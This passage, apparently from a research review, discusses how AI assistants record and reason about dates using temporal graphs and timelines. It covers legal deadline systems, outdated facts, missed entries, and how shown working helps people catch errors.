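Sometimes order determines which fact is still true. In one case, a user's notes gave two figures for the stars needed to reach the gold level at Starbucks, first 125 and later 120. The system retrieved both, and the model gave the old figure. A temporal graph can give the old fact an end date, but only if the system detects that the new fact replaces it.

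These studies can't fully separate extraction, retrieval and inference. The SAGE audit checked that the evidence was in storage, but not that the graph linked it to the right people and things. In TReMu, a wrong answer could come from a wrongly inferred date, a note that the system didn't retrieve or a faulty program, and the accuracy scores combine all three. The legal system differs from direct answering in several ways, and Zhyrko and colleagues point out that, with the same software, a plain list of dates might work as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for recording dates and letting software calculate with them than for any particular kind of graph.

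### What a person can check

An answer of "25 days" gives the user nothing to check. If the assistant also shows that the shoes date from 10 January and the broken laces from 24 January, the user can see the mistake. A link from each entry to the original conversation would let the user check the dates too. CRAFT's timelines similarly quote a phrase from the report beside each symptom. The phrase shows that the report mentions the symptom, but not necessarily when the symptom began. The researchers didn't score these quotations.

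The legal system shows the event it counted from, the rule it applied and the dates it calculated along the way, so a reader can find errors even when the answer is correct. In one case, the system counted from the wrong date and mistook an earlier grievance for the claim, but still reached the right verdict. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its working in two of seven replies showed that a claim was late, but its verdict was that the claim was in time, which would have seriously misled a lawyer who read only the verdict.

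A graph can also make corrections easier if it records how one date depends on another. Suppose Mira's graph records that her studio rental started five months before it ended. If someone corrects the end from August to October, software can move the start from March to May. A simple list of dates would still show a March start, so the rental would appear to have lasted seven months.

Software can also leave a decision to the person. When several events could plausibly start the legal deadline, the system lists them with the deadline each would give. This is useful because choosing between them may require legal judgement.

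Missing entries are harder to notice than wrong ones. In a small trial, a legal professional reviewed the system's output for three immigration documents. All 18 entries were correct, but six relevant dates were missing, and the system's own check for omissions caught only two of them. The four it missed included dates with only a month and a year, and one with the month in Dutch. The trial was too small to show how common such omissions are, but missing evidence was also the most frequent cause of error in the SAGE audit. Checking for omissions still requires reading the source, which reduces the time a timeline saves.

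People reviewing a model's drafts do find mistakes, such as the wrong labels LexTime's reviewers found on 23% of the drafted questions. But the high acceptance rate for the vaccine timelines suggests that reviewers may also let doubtful output through. None of these studies measured whether people catch more errors with a timeline than without one, or how much longer it takes them.
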